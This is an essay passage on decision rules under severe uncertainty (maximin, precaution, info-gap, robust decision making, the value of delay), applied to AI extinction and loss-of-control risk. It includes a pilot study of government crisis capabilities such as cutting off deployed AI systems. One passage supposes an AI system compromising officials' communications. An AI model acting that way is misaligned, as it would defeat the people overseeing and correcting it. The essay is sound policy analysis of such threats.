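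Touzet and colleagues also looked at risk modeling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about how a model will behave, because training produces the model's internal workings and nobody has a full blueprint of them. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that can be proven safe. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. They don't say what that level should be, because they think it is a question for democratic debate.

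## Choosing what to do without a known worst case

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone has established how bad the worst case is. Some decision rules compare the worst outcome of each option, so they work only once someone has specified those outcomes. Others start from an estimate or from a result that people need, and their supporters say they work without a specified worst case.

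### Maximin

The simplest rule based on worst cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits it to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from game theory. The decision-maker treats nature as an opponent who waits for the decision and then picks the outcome that is worst for the decision-maker.

Suppose a country is deciding whether human operators or an AI system should run its power grid. An analyst lists three scenarios and gives each result a value, where higher is better.

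| Option | Ordinary year | Heat wave | Staff shortage | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| AI system | 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The AI system is the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is 40 and the human operators' is 10. A colleague then thinks of a fourth scenario, in which one fault shuts down every copy of the system at once. The result would be 80 with human operators and −500 with the AI system. The AI system's worst outcome is now −500 and the human operators' is still 10, so the maximin choice changes to the human operators.

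The grid is the same as before, and only the list has changed. Maximin also ignores how likely the fault is. A fault with a one-in-a-billion chance would hardly affect the average result, but it would still reverse the choice. Somebody therefore has to decide which scenarios are realistic enough to include.

Other rules for unknown probabilities have the same weakness. One treats all scenarios as equally likely. Under this rule, the AI system averages about 57 and human operators 47 across the first three scenarios, but adding the fourth changes the averages to −82.5 and 55. Another rule, minimax regret, measures how far each result falls short of the best one available in the same scenario and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The AI system's largest shortfall is 10 with three scenarios and 580 with four, while the human operators' is 30 in both cases.

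These rules can also differ on which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses Hansson's example of a dying lake that a chemical might save. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water (−5), but losing the lake would be worse (−12). Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, or whether the lake would recover or die regardless. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, while adding the chemical could lead to both losses (−17). Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because the result could then be at most 5 worse than that of the other choice, compared with 7 for leaving the lake alone.

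Maximin can be absurdly cautious when the worst outcomes are mild. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) gives the example of choosing one of several envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202. Another contains one of six amounts ranging from $2 to $500 million. A person following maximin would take the first envelope, giving up a chance at $500 million to guarantee at least $201 instead of $2.

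### When precaution makes sense

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on a danger before scientists are certain about it. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters point to substances such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and often acted too late to prevent severe harm.

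In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version that amounts to using maximin only under four conditions, which he drew largely from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

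*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, an extra $50 doesn't justify the risk of being shot.

The second and third conditions keep the rule from requiring the $201 envelope, since most people would care about a fortune and could accept getting $2. The fourth excludes far-fetched scenarios, but applying it requires a judgement about what is possible, and Betz and Katzav disagree on how to make that judgement. Extinction from AI clearly meets the third condition, and the wide disagreement among experts suggests that it meets the first. It is disputed whether extinction meets the fourth, because the known routes to it include unproven steps. The second is probably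 the hardest to meet, because people expect large benefits from AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that broader versions of the precautionary principle defeat themselves. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he points out that every option carries risks, so a universal demand for precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, allowing advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe, but banning it could prevent the development of medicines that would have saved lives.

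The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual reply, that his objection applies only to a principle that any risk can trigger. Most versions concern severe harm, and the harms from acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply when only one option could end in catastrophe. It is weaker for AI, because banning it might remove humanity's best protection against an engineered disease. Both options would then have extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin couldn't choose between them. People would have to compare how plausible the two routes to extinction are, as Hansson's tests require.

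RAND's Vermeer argued in Scientific American that his team's extinction study was no reason to halt AI, because people care so much about AI's benefits. His argument relied on something close to the second condition.

One answer to Vermeer is that a pause would only postpone most of the benefits. Another is that people can care about the benefits and still meet the condition. The economist Jonathan Aldred thinks it holds whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it, and extinction is the obvious candidate. Vermeer also calls the catastrophe highly uncertain, but under Gardiner's first condition a lack of reliable probabilities counts in favour of precaution. His strongest remaining argument is that a pause would also harm people if AI would otherwise have cured their diseases. Estimating how many would require medical and economic analysis, which RAND's physical calculations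 don't include.

Sunstein now accepts that maximin can be rational when nobody can assign probabilities. But he worries that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, since people hardly need a principle to justify removing a terrible danger when they would lose almost nothing by doing so. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, a ban would make little sense even without probabilities. For AI, the answers to both questions are very large. He thinks eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains", so answering his questions clarifies the stakes but doesn't settle the choice.

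### How wrong an estimate can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for situations in which nobody can identify the limits of what is possible. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that a worst case that includes everything the laws of science allow is too cautious to be useful. He instead asks how wrong an estimate could be before a plan stops giving an acceptable result.

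The method needs a best estimate *ũ* of some uncertain quantity *u*, a result *R* that depends on the plan and on *u*, and the lowest acceptable result *r*. A plan's robustness is the largest error α for which

*R* ≥ *r* whenever |*u* − *ũ*| ≤ α

Suppose a company estimates that an AI system will make ten serious mistakes a month. The company could give the system broad or limited access to its computers. Broad access is worth 100 at that rate and loses 10 for each extra mistake, while limited access is worth 80 and loses 5.

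| Extra mistakes a month | Broad access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 |

If the company needs a result of at least 70, broad access is more robust because it can tolerate three extra mistakes, while limited access can tolerate only two. If the company needs only 50, limited access is more robust because it can tolerate six extra mistakes, while broad access can tolerate five. The company can make this comparison without knowing the largest possible number of mistakes.

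A new technology often promises more than the old one but is more uncertain, which Ben-Haim calls the innovation dilemma. In his approach, the choice depends on what people need. If the old technology reliably meets their needs, they should keep it, and if it clearly doesn't, they have good reason to change. He adds that in many situations, though not all, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities.

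### Sniedovich's objection

For each size of error, info-gap theory finds the worst result within that distance of an estimate, then chooses the plan that can withstand the largest error. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich regards it as an old method under a new name. In 2007 Sniedovich proved that its basic model is a special case of maximin. *Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014) says that mathematicians had known the largest error a plan can withstand as its "radius of stability" since about 1960.

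He also objects that the method searches only near an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, is probably poor. In the company's case, the method gives broad access a tolerance of three extra mistakes whether the true number might reach 20 or 20,000, because it doesn't test numbers that high. A different estimate can also lead to a different plan. In one of his examples, an investor divides money between two assets. The method puts 60% into the first if their estimated values are 16 and 14, but 50% if both are estimated at 20. An investor who trusts neither pair of estimates has no reason to prefer either split.

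Ben-Haim (2010) replies that info-gap isn't confined to errors near the estimate, because the range it considers usually expands without limit. He accepts that maximin can always *describe* an info-gap choice. For instance, a company that needs 70 and chooses broad access behaves as if it used maximin and believed there could be at most three extra mistakes. But if it actually thinks there could be five, under maximin it should choose limited access, which guarantees 55 instead of 50. Under info-gap it should still choose broad access, because that plan delivers 70 over a wider range of errors, although neither plan can guarantee 70 if there are five extra mistakes.

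*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* answers that such comparisons fix the size of the error in advance. In Sniedovich's proof, the decision-maker chooses the plan and the size of the error together, and the two models then agree. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) called using a radius of stability against severe uncertainty incautious. In the same issue of the journal, Ben-Haim called his critic's discussion "tendentious".

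Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim seems right that people can calculate robustness without specifying a worst case. But people can't tell from the robustness figure alone whether to be reassured. A tolerance of three extra mistakes is plenty if the estimate is probably within one of the truth, but almost useless if it could be wrong by a thousand. Ben-Haim leaves this to the analyst's judgement, so the analyst still needs some idea of how bad things could get. Info-gap also covers only errors in the quantities included in the model. If the AI system could do a new kind of harm, the count of mistakes would not include it, however large an error the company allowed for.

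### Plans that can change

In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, planners test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails and try to repair it. They do this instead of looking for the best plan for the most likely future.

Suppose a coastal city tests three sea walls against 1,000 combinations of sea-level rise, storms and building costs. A low wall fails in 400 of them, mostly because of flooding, and a high wall fails in 300, mostly because the city can't afford it. A low wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one fails in only 100, always because the sea rises faster than builders can add to the wall. Even if the planners disagree about how likely each future is, they can see that the third wall's main weakness is rapid sea-level rise and that the city should watch for it.

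An adaptive plan includes signposts, which are measurements people use to decide when to change course. A signpost must leave enough time to act. If raising the wall takes ten years and the sea rises one centimetre a year, work must start while the water is at least ten centimetres below the dangerous level. If an AI system's dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to prepare, the ability will double three times in that time. The signpost would have to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level, where the system might still look harmless.

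According to Mengesha and colleagues, planners have used this approach in Dutch flood protection and American defence. They warn that a plan can become outdated if nobody revisits it. The American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the official list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### Preparing for an AI crisis

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study that applied these ideas to AI. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises, without estimating how likely each crisis was. The paper reports eight scenarios in each of four threat classes, which would make 32, but it gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

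They defined a capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off AI systems already in use. For each scenario they asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. They identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13.

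The team then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that would help in many scenarios without doing serious damage, while another counted only those with no substitute in the most severe scenarios. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

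But four of the five rules use the same minimum standard of effectiveness, so some agreement between them is to be expected. The fifth counts only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, and its ranking is very different. Mobilising institutions could do this in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use could do it in 32%, the highest share. A government would still have to choose between measures that help a little almost everywhere and measures that could be decisive in a few cases.

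Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, its chance of having all 12 would be

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If each capability were at 99%, the combined probability would be about 89%. If each were at 90%, making one of them certain would raise the combined probability only to about 31%, so preparing for loss of control piecemeal may achieve little until nearly all the capabilities are in place. Biological scenarios required few of the 13 capabilities, and the team thought existing institutions could handle more of the response.

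Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold these results strongly. They did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and the ratings for actions that no government has taken are informed guesses. Only seven scenarios involved an existential threat. The study gives every scenario equal weight, so adding more of one kind would change the ranking. It covers what a government would need, but not what any government already has or when to invest. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can carry out such an exercise than that the ranking is right.

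### Scenarios that are not on the list

A plan that succeeds in every listed scenario could still fail in one that nobody listed. A capability that helps in 25 of 28 scenarios would not necessarily help in 89% of all possible crises, because the scenarios are not a random sample. Planners can only choose from crises that people have thought of.

Plans made for listed scenarios also protect against an unlisted one if it resembles a listed one in the respect that matters. A team that can shut down a data centre can do so whether the AI system inside is attacking a bank or doing something nobody has imagined. The plans fail if an unlisted scenario removes something they all depend on. For example, they might all assume that officials can trust their own communications, which an AI system might have compromised.

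Planners can look for these shared assumptions by taking a plan that succeeded in every scenario and asking what would have to be true for it to fail, even if they can't yet explain how that would happen. They can also favour limits on access to things that many kinds of harm require, such as money or dangerous materials. Neither method covers everything, but both depend less on the list of scenarios than a ranking does.

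### The price of waiting

If people don't know what could go wrong, it seems sensible to prefer steps they can undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Delay can also help, because people may learn something before they commit. Sunstein cites guidance that advised American regulators to consider delay when they lacked data, but also warned that delay has drawbacks.

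Suppose that an irreversible release would gain 100 if the system is safe and lose 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45

A year of further study would cost 10. If the study were certain to reveal any danger, the company would release the system only if it was safe, and the expected value would be

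(0.95 × 100) − 10 = 85

If the study could reveal nothing, waiting would give 45 − 10 = 35, which is worse than releasing the system now. In general, let *p* be the probability of danger, *d* the chance that the study would detect it, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous system and *c* the cost of waiting. Delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With these numbers, the study needs more than a 20% chance of detecting the danger to be worth waiting for. Being able to reverse the release changes the result by reducing *L*, the loss from a dangerous system. If the company could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 100, releasing now would be worth 90, while waiting for a perfect study would be worth 85.

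This calculation needs only a lower bound on the loss, not the worst case. If *p* is 5%, *d* is 50% and *c* is 10, any loss above 400 justifies waiting, so someone who has shown that the system could cause a loss of 500 doesn't have to establish whether it could cause a loss of a million. But the calculation does need a probability, and if *L* has no limit, even a tiny chance of danger would justify waiting, however large *c* is. Weitzman found the same difficulty with climate change.

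Delay is least useful when nobody uses the time to learn anything, or when a less careful competitor goes ahead. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. A step that is reversible at first may become irreversible later. A country that gives an AI system control of its power grid can return control to human operators after a month, but after ten years there may be nobody left who knows how to run it.
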